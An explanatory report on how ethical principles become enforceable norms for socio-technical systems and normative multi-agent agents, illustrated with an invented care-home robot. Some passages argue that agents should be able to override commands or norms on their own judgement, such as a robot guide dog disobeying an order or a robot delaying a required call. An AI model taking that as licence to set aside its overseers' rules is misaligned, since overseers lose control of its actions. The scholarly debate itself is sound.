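# Turning ethical principles into norms for socio-technical systems, and building agents that reason about them

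## Principles, values, norms and institutions

A socio-technical system is a group of people, organisations and technical components that act together under shared rules, such as a hospital or an online marketplace. Many of the technical components are now agents, programs that choose their own actions towards goals, often on behalf of a person or an organisation. Ethical principles such as fairness or respect for autonomy apply to these systems, but a program cannot carry out a principle directly. Somebody has to turn it into rules, put the rules in force, and build agents that can reason about them. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists have each worked on part of this job, as have researchers in normative multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that studies groups of agents that can follow, break, enforce and change explicitly written norms. These disciplines share most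 of their vocabulary but use it differently.

In an invented care home, a mobile robot patrols at night. It can detect that a resident has fallen and speak to her, and it is allowed to call the duty nurse. One resident, Ruth, does not want a nurse in her room every time she slips, but the manager does not want anyone lying on the floor for an hour.

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, pair each artificial agent with a principal, the person or organisation that the agent represents and that is accountable for what the pair does. In their account, the principal becomes more accountable as the agent becomes more autonomous. The robot's principal is the home, which is accountable if the robot fails to call.

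### Principles, values and norms

A principle is a general ethical standard, such as respect for autonomy. This principle applies in Ruth's case because she is an adult with a say in who enters her room. But the principle alone is not enough to decide whether the robot should call at three in the morning when Ruth is on the floor and either insists she is fine or is silent.

A value is something worth promoting, such as privacy or safety. A norm is a rule about what someone must, must not or may do under stated conditions. The literature often does not distinguish principles from values. For example, *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) calls beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice the four bioethical "values (or principles)". This is mostly harmless in conversation, but confusing values with norms is more serious because the two need different tests.

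An agent either complies with a norm or violates it, but it can promote values such as privacy and safety to different degrees. Suppose the home rules that the robot must call within two minutes of a fall, so that a call after 110 seconds complies and one after 130 seconds doesn't. Calling at once does a lot for safety and very little for Ruth's privacy, waiting ten minutes does roughly the reverse, and waiting two minutes gives some of each. Osman describes one way to compute these degrees. Researchers define the value by an equation over states of the world (the gender pay gap, for gender equality) and then assess a norm by how far it promotes the value in the states that follow. In the care home, safety might be the average time residents spend on the floor, and privacy the number of unwanted visits. The choice of equation is itself contestable. For income inequality alone, Osman lists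 the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, and adds that there are many more.

Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish values, which motivate a person from within, from norms, which work from outside as expectations that people have of one another. They give examples where the two diverge, including a vaccination mandate that conflicts with a person's own values and a strict mask rule that most passengers ignore. Even perfect compliance would not show that a norm serves a value, since people also comply because they fear sanctions (responses, positive or negative, to how someone has behaved under a norm).

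### Norms that create facts

The duty to call the nurse is a regulative norm because it governs conduct. The rule "a nod in answer to the robot's question counts as consent to a visit" is a constitutive norm because it creates an institutional fact, consent. The robot cannot obey or break this rule. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a manual for analysing rules in texts, makes a similar distinction. Regulative statements describe actors' duties and discretion, while constitutive statements introduce or modify parts of the setting. *IG Parser* (2025), a paper on software for the same kind of analysis, lists actors, actions, venues and rights among those parts.

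Money is the standard example of an institutional fact. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) note in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money. Later the promissory notes of certain individuals counted too, and today most money is data in a computer. Its physical form changed, but people continued to agree that something counted as money.

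Constitutive norms also confer powers, which are different from permissions. Andrighetto and colleagues repeat an old example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of different religions unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, his superiors may punish him, but the couple are still married. The same could easily happen in the care home. If a nurse takes a resident's signature without the witness that house rules require, the nurse has broken a rule, but the signature may still count as valid consent.

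A robot's sensors detect posture and sound, but its duty to call for help depends on falls and consent. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a fall, such as lying below knee height for twenty seconds, and what silence counts as. If silence counts as declining help, the robot will leave an unconscious resident on the floor while complying with every regulative norm.

### Written and unwritten norms

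Staff in the home knock before they enter a bedroom. This is a social norm, which nobody wrote down and a new nurse learns by watching. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, describe social norms as standards that emerge from repeated behaviour and last only as long as people keep repeating it. They contrast these with injunctive or legal norms, which a group agrees on explicitly. Breaking a social norm typically lowers the offender's standing with the others, as Andrighetto and colleagues note, while a written norm can specify a fine.

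Computer scientists work with both. In simulations, norms can emerge as agents copy or learn from one another. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) reports that most studies count a norm as established once 90 per cent of the agents have adopted it. Engineers of working systems mostly write the norms in explicitly. The agent then doesn't need to detect that a custom has formed, but the robot will enter Ruth's room without knocking unless someone thinks to include a norm about knocking.

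### The five parts of a norm

Writing a norm down completely is harder than it looks. The most common aid is ADICO, a scheme from political science that Crawford and Ostrom introduced in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) to analyse how people govern shared resources and deal with other collective problems. The acronym stands for the scheme's five parts: attributes (who the norm applies to), deontic (must, must not or may), aim (the action or outcome), condition (when and where) and "or else" (what follows a violation). Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a train ticket, and the care-home rule takes the same form.

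| Part | Ticket norm | Care-home norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | a passenger of public transport | a robot on night duty |
| Deontic | must | must |
| Aim | have a valid ticket | call the duty nurse within two minutes |
| Condition | when riding public transport | when a resident has fallen and has not declined help |
| Or else | pay a fine | the manager withdraws the robot from service |

Filling in the table requires decisions that the sentence "the robot should call for help" leaves open. The condition depends on the constitutive norms about falls and refusals. The "or else" cannot sensibly apply to the robot, which has no money to pay a fine, so it applies to the home. Winikoff and colleagues point out that an "or else" is usually itself another norm. For example, the manager must withdraw the robot, or else the inspectorate must fine the home. The sequence stops only at a punishment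 that somebody can impose by force, such as closing the home.

The deontic in the robot's original norm was "may", which only permits it to call. Winikoff and colleagues leave "may" out of their agent design on the ground that a permission does not constrain behaviour, since the robot complies whether it calls or not. But a permission can also make an exception to a prohibition. If another norm forbids the robot to pass on anything it observes in a bedroom, every call would be a violation without the permission. The permission still does not settle whether to call, so a robot that has only a permission needs some other ground for deciding, such as the values at stake.

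The word "norm" has different meanings in political science and computing. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) explains that Crawford and Ostrom reserve "rule" for a statement with all five parts. A statement without the "or else" is a "norm", and one that also lacks the deontic is a "strategy" ("when a resident falls, the robot calls the nurse"). Computer scientists call the full five-part statement a norm, and we use the word that way in this report.

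Watkins and Westphal also found that ordinary talk fits the grammar badly. They studied ten groups that restore oak woodland around Chicago, with 80 interviews and more than 50 observed meetings and workdays. They first tried to code the transcripts sentence by sentence with standard software, but this failed because people described how things get done in anecdotes and scattered the parts of one statement across one or more interviews. The researchers had to reconstruct the statements by hand, and they agreed on 80 per cent of a first batch. They also found that norms in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, which carry emotional sanctions such as guilt or pride but no tangible penalty, guided people's actions alongside the rules. Interviewing night staff to identify norms for a care robot would probably require similar manual work.

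### Institutions, regimentation and enforcement

Each norm in the home depends on other rules and roles. The duty to call, for example, needs a definition of consent, a duty nurse and someone to check the logs. Social scientists call such an arrangement of shared prescriptions an institution. Watkins and Westphal warn that the word does not mean the building or the bureaucracy inside it. Most authors mean something close to what the economist Douglass North called the "rules of the game".

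In computing, an institution is a set of norms, roles and procedures written down so that software can apply it. Kampik and colleagues define it more thinly, as a coherent set of norms that its makers create and evaluate as a unit. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, use the word for the agents or frameworks that monitor and maintain the norms. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, give the most explicit version, in which an institution is a tuple

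⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

of artifacts, roles, actions and the norms that link them. None of these refers to anything concrete yet. A separate mapping, the grounding, ties roles to particular agents, institutional actions to physical behaviours, and artifacts to objects. Their example is football: children in a meadow can ground the field as the meadow and the goalposts as two trees, and robots at a competition can ground the same institution in other objects. In the care home, "duty nurse" would map to whoever holds the post tonight and "call for help" to dialling a certain number. A second home with another make of robot could keep the institution and replace only the grounding. The idea is a close relative of "counts as".

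An institution can secure its norms in two ways. Regimentation makes a violation impossible. Enforcement leaves violation possible, and someone detects it and responds. Singh, Arrott and colleagues, in *The Uses of Norms*, describe the software counterparts: a guard that lets only compliant actions through, or a monitor that watches what agents do and reports violations. Andrighetto and colleagues use tickets again. A platform door that opens only for a valid ticket regiments the norm, while a train that anyone can board, with inspectors and fines, enforces it. (They add that even a metro barrier only makes violation rare, because people can break barriers.)

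Prohibitions are easier to regiment than obligations. A lock keeps the robot out of the bathroom, but to regiment an obligation, a designer must force the action. Nobody can do that to a night nurse, but a designer can do it to the robot by wiring its fall detector directly to the telephone. For calling, the robot is then an alarm and no longer an agent, so it will call for help even when Ruth has only sat down on the carpet to look for her glasses.

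Slavkovik and colleagues think designers of digital systems find this trade too tempting, since constraining people is much easier on a screen than in a street. They argue that making violations impossible can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe. In one of their cases, a robot guide dog receives the command to walk forward on a green light while a car is running the red. If the dog could not disobey, it would lead its owner into the car's path. The argument is persuasive where designers cannot foresee the situations that will arise, as in a bedroom at night, but less so for a medicine cupboard, where a lock and a short list of authorised staff cover nearly everything.

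### How the field began

The first well-known proposal to govern artificial agents by norms made no provision for disobedience. Shoham and Tennenholtz published a preliminary version in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and the full version in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They imagined about a hundred mobile robots in one building, each with its own programmer. Having one programmer for all of them was unrealistic, and negotiating every encounter could overwhelm the robots. A social law such as "keep to the right" avoids head-on collisions without a single programmer or constant negotiation.

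Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on a grid of n × n squares. Under the first law, every robot moves constantly along one snaking loop through the whole grid. No two robots collide, and each reaches any goal in a number of steps at most proportional to n². But the law is inefficient, since a robot may have to tour the entire grid to reach a nearby square. The second law assumes that robots can sense others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the floor, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and lets robots plan nearly optimal routes. They also proved that finding a useful social law automatically is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Their approach assumes that "each programmer will obey these laws" and can count on the others to do so.

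In 1993 the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot proposed treating both legal and computer systems as normative systems, in which what agents do can depart from what they ought to do. In 1996 they supplied a logic for "counts as", to express how an institution empowers someone to create a fact such as a marriage. Andrighetto and colleagues give probably the best practical reason for allowing for violations, which is that designers who rule out illegal behaviour by definition cannot specify what should happen when it occurs.

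A research community formed around these ideas in the following decade. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2005), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a symposium on the subject in Britain, and seminars followed in 2007, 2009 and 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The 2012 seminar brought together about forty specialists and led to the volume by Andrighetto and colleagues. Its opening chapter gives three definitions of a normative multi-agent system, but no single definition of "norm". One stresses the social function of norms, and another the mechanisms for representing, communicating and enforcing them. A third requires that agents can decide whether to follow the norms and that the system specifies how far agents may change them, and the robots on the grid meet neither condition.

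### Three grades of agent

How much an institution can leave to its members depends on what they can reason about. Kampik and colleagues sort agents into three grades.

A norm-unaware agent has no concept of norms, but others can still regiment it, as the care home does when it wires the fall detector to the telephone.

A norm-aware agent can recognise a norm, decide whether to follow it, and adapt its behaviour if it does. According to Kampik and colleagues, the decision depends on how well the norm fits the agent's goals, the penalty for breaking it, and the likelihood of enforcement. To follow a norm, the agent may add a step to its plan, as a traveller does by buying a ticket before boarding. A norm-aware care robot could detect that the two-minute limit is about to pass while Ruth is getting to her feet, and delay the call even though this would be recorded as a violation.

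A value-aware agent can do all this and can also help make and revise norms, because it reasons about which values a norm supports. After some months, such a robot might report that most calls following minor slips led to visits nobody wanted, and propose a longer limit for residents who are talking and moving. Osman defines value-aware AI differently, as a system that understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. The definitions overlap, but Osman requires explanation, which Kampik and colleagues do not list, and does not require the ability to revise norms. A claim that a system is "value-aware" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition its makers had in mind.

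To guide the robot's conduct, the home begins with a principle, respect for autonomy, and derives from it a rule precise enough to check. That rule joins a set of norms, where it competes with rules that serve other values, such as safety. An institution then supplies the roles, the definitions and the response to violations, and an agent applies the norm in a particular situation. Mistakes made early carry through to the later steps, which seldom correct them. If the home has wrongly decided that silence counts as refusal, a more capable agent will only apply the error more reliably, unless it can recognise that the norm no longer serves its purpose and the institution gives it some way to act on that.

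## Why machine ethics and organisational practice do not meet

Two groups work on turning a principle such as autonomy into a decision such as whether to call the nurse. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines can decide ethically, start with the agent and the choice it faces. Companies and public bodies start with the principle and hire staff to apply it. Neither group has concentrated on the norms that connect principles to decisions.

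### One machine at a time

Much of machine ethics concerns what a single machine should do when every option is bad. The usual example is the trolley problem, where someone can save five people only by an act that kills one other person. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, call such work "ethics in the small". They also apply the label to more practical research, such as a method for verifying that an agent always selects the most ethical of its plans, given a ranking of ethical requirements.

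Chopra and Singh doubt that ethical dilemmas are useful. Philosophers have argued for centuries without settling on one principle, and surveys that ask the public about such dilemmas are "little more than parlor games". Broad maxims are no more useful, since no agent can compute all the consequences of its actions, and even a machine allowed to do anything harmless to humans needs somebody to decide what counts as harm.

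Chopra and Singh's main objection is that this research focuses on the decisions of individual agents when it should ask whether the sociotechnical system is ethical. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, but so is letting the family starve, so he has no acceptable option. Chopra and Singh decline to judge Valjean and instead fault the society that put him in this position. Given a set of values V, they define a system as ethical at a time t exactly when its outcomes at t align with V.

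Under this definition, outcomes matter more than norms, and whether a system is ethical depends on whose values are used as V. Ruth's care home may be ethical by the manager's values, because nobody lies on the floor for an hour, but unethical by Ruth's, because nurses keep coming into her room. A system can also stop being ethical without anyone changing a rule, if its outcomes or people's values change over time.

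Chopra and Singh describe a lender whose algorithm uses no racial criterion but increasingly rejects creditworthy black applicants. In one version, the regulator investigates, finds that the lender broke no norm and was not negligent, and clears it. The lender was accountable, because it had to explain itself, but not to blame. The regulator can then change the norms, for instance by requiring lenders to monitor their outcomes and report quarterly. The example supports their position well, because an agent that considers one application at a time cannot detect a pattern that appears only across thousands.

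### A research agenda for whole systems

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) turned the objection into a research agenda in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*. Singh co-wrote both papers. An agent's individual "ethical posture" is how it responds to the preferences of the people it affects. A system's ethical posture is how its designers treat the preferences of all stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in how the system works. An egalitarian system minimises differences in how well it satisfies each stakeholder's preferences, while a utilitarian one maximises total welfare, however unequal the result. The care home can illustrate the agenda's six questions.

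| Topic | What researchers should work out | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | how to describe a system and an agent so that ethics can enter | which rules and whose values the robot has on record |
| Decision making | how an agent takes account of its user, other people and the system | whether to call when Ruth objects |
| Verification | whether the written rules fit a stated posture | whether the rules always put safety before privacy |
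| Simulation | what happens when particular kinds of people use the system | how many unwanted visits follow if most residents are like Ruth |
| Learning | how an agent can find out what people value | what Ruth's reactions to past visits reveal |
| Negotiation | how stakeholders can agree on the rules | how residents and the manager settle the time limit |

Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that an agent can learn much about people's preferences by asking them directly. They cite an experiment in which answers to hypothetical trolley questions did not predict what people did in real life. Preferences also change with the situation. In their example, Charlie is visually impaired and values safety over privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. The agent has no reason to do this when a trusted friend travels with him, but it would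 have to learn that from what Charlie does and from what he and others approve of.

They also distinguish stakeholders from principals, who make decisions in the system. A patient being transferred between hospital departments is generally only a stakeholder. Ruth is in much the same position, since the robot acts for the home and she has to live with the result. Whether she has any influence depends on who takes part when the home writes its rules.

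Both papers describe machine ethics as the study of single agents. That description may be somewhat too simple, because their authors wanted to change the field.

### Can an agent act well in a bad system?

Chopra and Singh write that whether an agent's actions are ethical "depends upon whether the relevant STS [sociotechnical system] is ethical". Almost everyone would judge Valjean to be better than a neighbour who robs the same baker to resell the bread, although both live in the same society and break the same norm, so the system cannot settle the matter completely. Chopra and Singh need not claim that it does, but faulting the society does not help to tell the two thieves apart.

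One of Chopra and Singh's own examples counts against their position. Don, a nurse, may not give a patient a controlled drug without a doctor's prescription, but he gives it when the patient is flat-lining. They say that Don remains accountable but might win acclaim if the patient lives. So Don can act well by breaking a norm, and we can recognise this only by appealing to the value the norm was meant to serve. Chopra and Singh reply that governance can turn a useful violation into a new rule. That works in a hospital that shares Don's concern for the patient, but in an institution with bad values nobody would revise the rule, and the nurse who broke it would still have done the right thing.

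A related difficulty is that their definition can count an organisation as ethical even when its rules are bad, if its staff make up for them. Suppose the care home orders the robot to ignore falls at night, but the nurses quietly check on every resident anyway. The outcomes are good, so the home counts as ethical. If the manager replaced those nurses with machines that followed orders, residents who fell at night would be left without help.

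An agent can therefore act well in a bad system, and sometimes the system depends on the agent doing so. But a weaker version of the objection still holds, because many harms arise from the rules or from the combined effect of many decisions. A better-behaved agent often cannot detect these harms, let alone correct them.

### Policies without practice

Organisations handle ethics by publishing principles, appointing ethics teams and adding reviews to product releases, and seldom debate trolley problems. Often an organisation adopts a policy but its practice doesn't change, which sociologists call "decoupling". Customers, journalists and regulators expect a policy, but acting on it would get in the way of the work. For example, the care home could promise in its brochure to respect residents' autonomy but leave the robot on its factory settings. This can happen without anyone lying, because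 staff may believe the policy is working if the organisation keeps poor track of outcomes.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked for decoupling in technology companies. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States, mostly engineers or product managers, who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. They asked whether these people got their practices adopted and, separately, whether products changed as a result.

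Adoption was going fairly well at the more mature companies. Products there went through an ethics review alongside the privacy and security reviews, and some teams had built fairness measurements into the platform engineers use to test new versions. The products themselves changed much less. A product team loses little by letting someone measure a problem, but fixing it takes time and may mean dropping a feature. One interviewee, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major launch three months before the date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This person's team also wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team considered the function a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

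Ethics staff won changes mostly by arguing that the law required them, that they would make the product better, or that the company was in the middle of a scandal. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement. But relying on these arguments changed what the staff worked on. Some teams moved from explainability and user agency to compliance, and work on problems that affected few users was hard to justify. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk and the work would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Ahlawat and colleagues call the ethics work that survives "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's minimum viable product.

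In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product roles, about half of them product managers. In the survey, 77 per cent said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. About 80 per cent had adopted at least one responsible practice, most commonly protecting data privacy (47 per cent), which one person can do without asking anyone. Only 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

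Smith and colleagues examined how these practices related to conditions at the respondents' workplaces, controlling for industry and company size. Leadership commitment, written principles and written policies were each associated with greater use of every practice. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of most practices, including audits and bias tests, but had no significant association with protecting privacy or documenting models and data.

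The strongest association was between written policies and adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. The paper's abstract describes this as making a practice "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates it, because odds are not probabilities. If 5 per cent of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that 43 per cent of people with one did, a rate nearly nine times as high. That is still a large difference, but the survey can't establish what caused it. Companies that already do adversarial testing may also be more likely to write policies. The answers are self-reported, and Google funded the research.

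The interviews are probably more informative than the regression. Earlier studies, based on what engineers and ethics staff said, described product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product goes ahead. The managers interviewed described themselves as guardrails who uphold standards that their superiors set. One simply trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool as responsible. Ethics staff in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that the product side makes the final call, while many product managers thought the call belonged to senior management or a specialist team. The two studies cover different people at different times, so they may not describe the same decisions. But principles, unlike full norms, do not state whom they bind, so everyone can reasonably suppose that acting on them is someone else's job.

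### Knowledge that does not arrive

Missing knowledge may be part of the explanation, along with authority and incentives. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) argues that even willing people would often fail because the knowledge they need does not reach the point of decision. The argument is conceptual and draws on earlier studies rather than new data.

In Gogoll's main example, an insurer builds software to calculate risk scores. One step converts customers' addresses into data about the small census area where they live, and these data correlate strongly with race and income. The data engineer knows about this step, the actuaries know that the scores set prices for health and life insurance, the lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race, and the marketing team knows that the company advertises its fairness. Nobody knows all of this, so nobody sees that the company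 may be charging people according to the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

Bringing the pieces together might not be enough, because engineers sort what they know into categories such as accuracy and data quality. In those terms, the census data are just a feature that predicts well. Gogoll calls this an "interpretive deficit". An engineer who sees the problem and objects faces "credibility attenuation", because colleagues trust engineers about software but not about ethics. Those colleagues may turn the objection into a request for another measurement, or send it to the lawyers, who don't understand the census step and advise caution.

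Gogoll also gives a formula. For a decision d, let R(d) be the set of ethically relevant connections between facts about the software and facts about its use. Let U(d) be those that somebody recognises and that colleagues take seriously enough to act on. The gap is

G(d) = 1 − |U(d)| / |R(d)|

Suppose a decision involves ten such connections. At least one person can see six of them, staff recognise three of those six, and colleagues act on one. The gap is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

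The model does not support Gogoll's conclusion that removing only one of the three obstacles produces "no net improvement". If training helped staff to recognise all six visible connections, and colleagues still acted on a third of what they heard, two would get through and the gap would fall to 0.8. If colleagues instead acted on everything that staff now recognise, three would get through and the gap would fall to 0.7. A single measure helps unless another obstacle blocks everything, but the model does support the weaker claim that no single measure is likely to close the gap.

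Lack of knowledge may explain only part of the trouble. The survey by Smith and colleagues fits Gogoll's account, since three-quarters of respondents were unsure what responsible use would look like. But two interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that people inside the company had known before a release about problems that later dominated the news, and that fixing them had not been a priority. Gogoll could attribute this to credibility attenuation, but the simpler reading is that these companies knew enough and released the product anyway.

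### Is "gap" the right word?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, reject the picture behind both decoupling and the knowledge gap, in which a principle is set at the top and conduct further down falls short of it. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support who design, evaluate or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The field is well chosen because people in it broadly agree that exploitation must stop, so indifference explains less than it would in an ordinary software company. The interviewees still disagreed sharply about what responsible work required.

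Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow an ethical concern through four moments, which can overlap and feed back into one another. The first, which they call perception, is what a person notices as an ethical issue. An interviewee identified as N works for an organisation that offers a chatbot to people who may be suffering exploitation. N sees data that could identify a user as a danger, because an abuser may be watching. E, who works with dark-web intelligence, sees the same kind of traceability as a way to find victims, and said "I'm going to exploit those data points as I see fit". Both could sign a statement in favour of privacy. A third interviewee, A, searches public and administrative records for patterns that suggest trafficking. When asked whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, A had almost nothing to say, and neither defended nor rejected the practice.

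Judgement means weighing one concern against others. B's team was building a screening tool for workers and considered adding photographs to distinguish people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided the risk to workers was too great. K, who builds tools for police and border settings, thought it right to accept weaker investigations to avoid identifying individuals.

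Whether anyone then acts is a matter of "situated action". D concluded that a tool for assessing the risk of forced labour required long contact with the people who would use it or be affected by it. D's fellowship provided no resources, contacts or mandate for this, and D lost motivation. L, a developer, held that whoever applies a technology is responsible for its ethics. G could refuse to share victims' data with the police, largely because G's unit had an official mandate for protection.

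The last moment, materialisation, is what ends up in the system. N's chatbot has no user accounts, collects no IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. E's commitment to responsible AI became spot checks for bias and audits of data sources. These test whether the results are reliable, but not whether anyone should have collected the data. What people build may also not last, as F described tools that lapsed after staff left.

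Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue from this that people form principles while applying them, rather than settling them beforehand. People work out what privacy requires when they face a particular dataset or user, and this changes how they understand the principle. If so, it is a mistake to ask how far practice departs from the principle, because the principle was still taking shape.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel are right about principles, but the word "gap" is still useful. Because privacy is only a principle, N and E can both claim to respect it, and neither has a fixed standard to fall short of. But with a norm such as "the chatbot must not store IP addresses", somebody can inspect the chatbot and find a violation. The word also suits companies where staff knew what fairness required but could not get it done. Do-Ngoc and Carmel themselves list the ways concerns are "lost or weakened" at each moment, and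 each looks like a small gap.

Their account also gives us no way to say that one practitioner took a principle more seriously than another. B's team interpreted privacy in practice when it left out the photographs, and so did E, for whom privacy meant only protecting the data E already held. To compare the two, we need a standard from outside the practice, and the views of the people affected are an obvious candidate. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend involving those people in design, though they interviewed no survivors or affected workers themselves.

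Fourteen interviews can establish that something happens and suggest how. N and E show that two committed people can draw opposite conclusions about the same kind of data. But the interviews cannot establish how common either view is, or at which moment most concerns disappear. Even if the sample were random, between a quarter and three-quarters of the field might share a view that seven of the 14 held. This sample was not random, since six people came through professional connections and five through referrals. The interviewees also described their own conduct, and nobody observed them at work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel say that they aim to develop theory, not to generalise.

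### What each side is missing

Outside pressure on the largest AI companies has recently become more specific. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 and agreed to its first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and it carries no penalties for missing a date. Smith and colleagues name outside pressure and commitment from senior management as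 the usual conditions for bringing practice back into line with policy. But a company can meet these deadlines and still decouple its practice from its policy. Whether the new team or the auditor can delay a release would be more telling.

The fairness measurements that Ahlawat and colleagues describe have a similar weakness. One ethics team got its metric into the company's testing platform, where engineers could see it, but found it hard to get anyone to act on it. In the terms of the ADICO scheme, the metric could serve as the condition of a norm, but the "must" and the "or else" were missing. Researchers on normative systems know how to write these parts, for example that a product team must not release a version whose disparity between groups exceeds some limit, or else a named executive withdraws it. They could also simulate the rule to look for side effects.

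They could not supply the executive, who needs both the authority to withdraw a profitable product and a reason to do so for users too few to affect the company's main figures. None of the six questions in the agenda of Murukannaiah and colleagues is about where that authority would come from. Companies do have people with the power to stop a release, but outside the areas covered by law, they have seldom given those people a rule definite enough to enforce.

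## From general principles to checkable rules

Robotics researchers have developed a procedure for writing ethical rules precise enough to enforce, called SLEEC after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that an agent should respect. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) shows how a group of people can derive such rules from general principles. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) includes that derivation as one stage in a process that covers an agent's whole development.

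The process has five stages. Developers first list the agent's capabilities. Together with ethicists, lawyers, users and others, they then draft the rules, which Calinescu and colleagues call elicitation. Software checks the draft for faults such as contradictions. Developers build the corrected rules into the agent, and finally they verify that a model of the agent obeys them. A failure at any stage sends the team back to an earlier one, and if no revision helps, the team should cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation as a good outcome, because it keeps an agent that would violate people's norms out of use. (The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed might doubt that many companies would see it that way.)

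### From autonomy to assent

The capabilities come first because a rule can refer only to things the agent can detect or do. A capability can also create the need for a rule. For example, a camera that detects falls also films whoever is in the room, so the system needs a rule about privacy. A principle can also require a new capability. If a robot can tell that someone is unwell, a duty of care means it should also have some way to fetch help.

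Calinescu and colleagues use the example of ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if it finds the user on the floor or if there is a fire. Its capabilities are divided into events and measures. An event, such as HumanOnFloor or SmokeDetectorAlarm, happens at a moment. A measure, such as userOccupied, is a value that the robot can look up when it needs to. Guidelines on AI ethics led to another measure, humanAssents, which is true if the user agrees to a call for help.

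No sensor can detect autonomy, so Townsend and colleagues ask stakeholders to choose a proxy for each principle, something concrete that the robot can act on and that represents what the principle protects. Assent, for example, is a proxy for autonomy. The stakeholders then connect the proxy to a capability, such as speech recognition, which lets the robot detect whether the user says yes. A principle can have several proxies. In Townsend and colleagues' example of a robot that helps people dress, the user's instructions are also a proxy for autonomy, and privacy has one proxy for being seen undressed and another for personal data.

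Townsend and colleagues begin with the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, which include justice, keeping faith and not doing harm. They add principles from laws, professional codes, AI guidelines and religious custom. They don't try to reduce the list to one principle, and they note that two philosophers have each claimed to do so, on incompatible grounds. This makes the lack of an agreed ethical theory, which Chopra and Singh raise as an objection to machine ethics, less of an obstacle here, because people who disagree about why privacy matters can still agree that the robot should close the curtains.

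Once the group has proxies, its members write a simple rule and look for cases where it goes wrong. The dressing robot's first rule is to open the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects autonomy, but the user may be undressed. The group therefore adds an exception, under which the robot refuses and explains why. A refusal could badly upset some users, so the group adds a second exception that overrides the first and has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues call these exceptions defeaters. They suggest stopping when more work no longer increases confidence in the rule, and they accept that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater.

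### Three rules for a care robot

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, turned this pattern into a small formal language, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A rule has the form:

**when** *trigger* **and** *condition* **then** *response* **within** *time* **unless** *condition* **then** *other response*

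The trigger is an event, and the conditions refer to measures. The response is an event that must happen, or must not happen if "not" precedes it. Only the trigger and the response are required, and a rule can have several "unless" clauses.

Unlike the five-part ADICO scheme, the form has no attributes, because every rule binds the same agent, and no "or else". The language does include an "otherwise", but it gives the agent a fallback, not a penalty. For example, if a firefighting drone starts filming near a bystander and cannot sound its alarm within two seconds, it must fly home.

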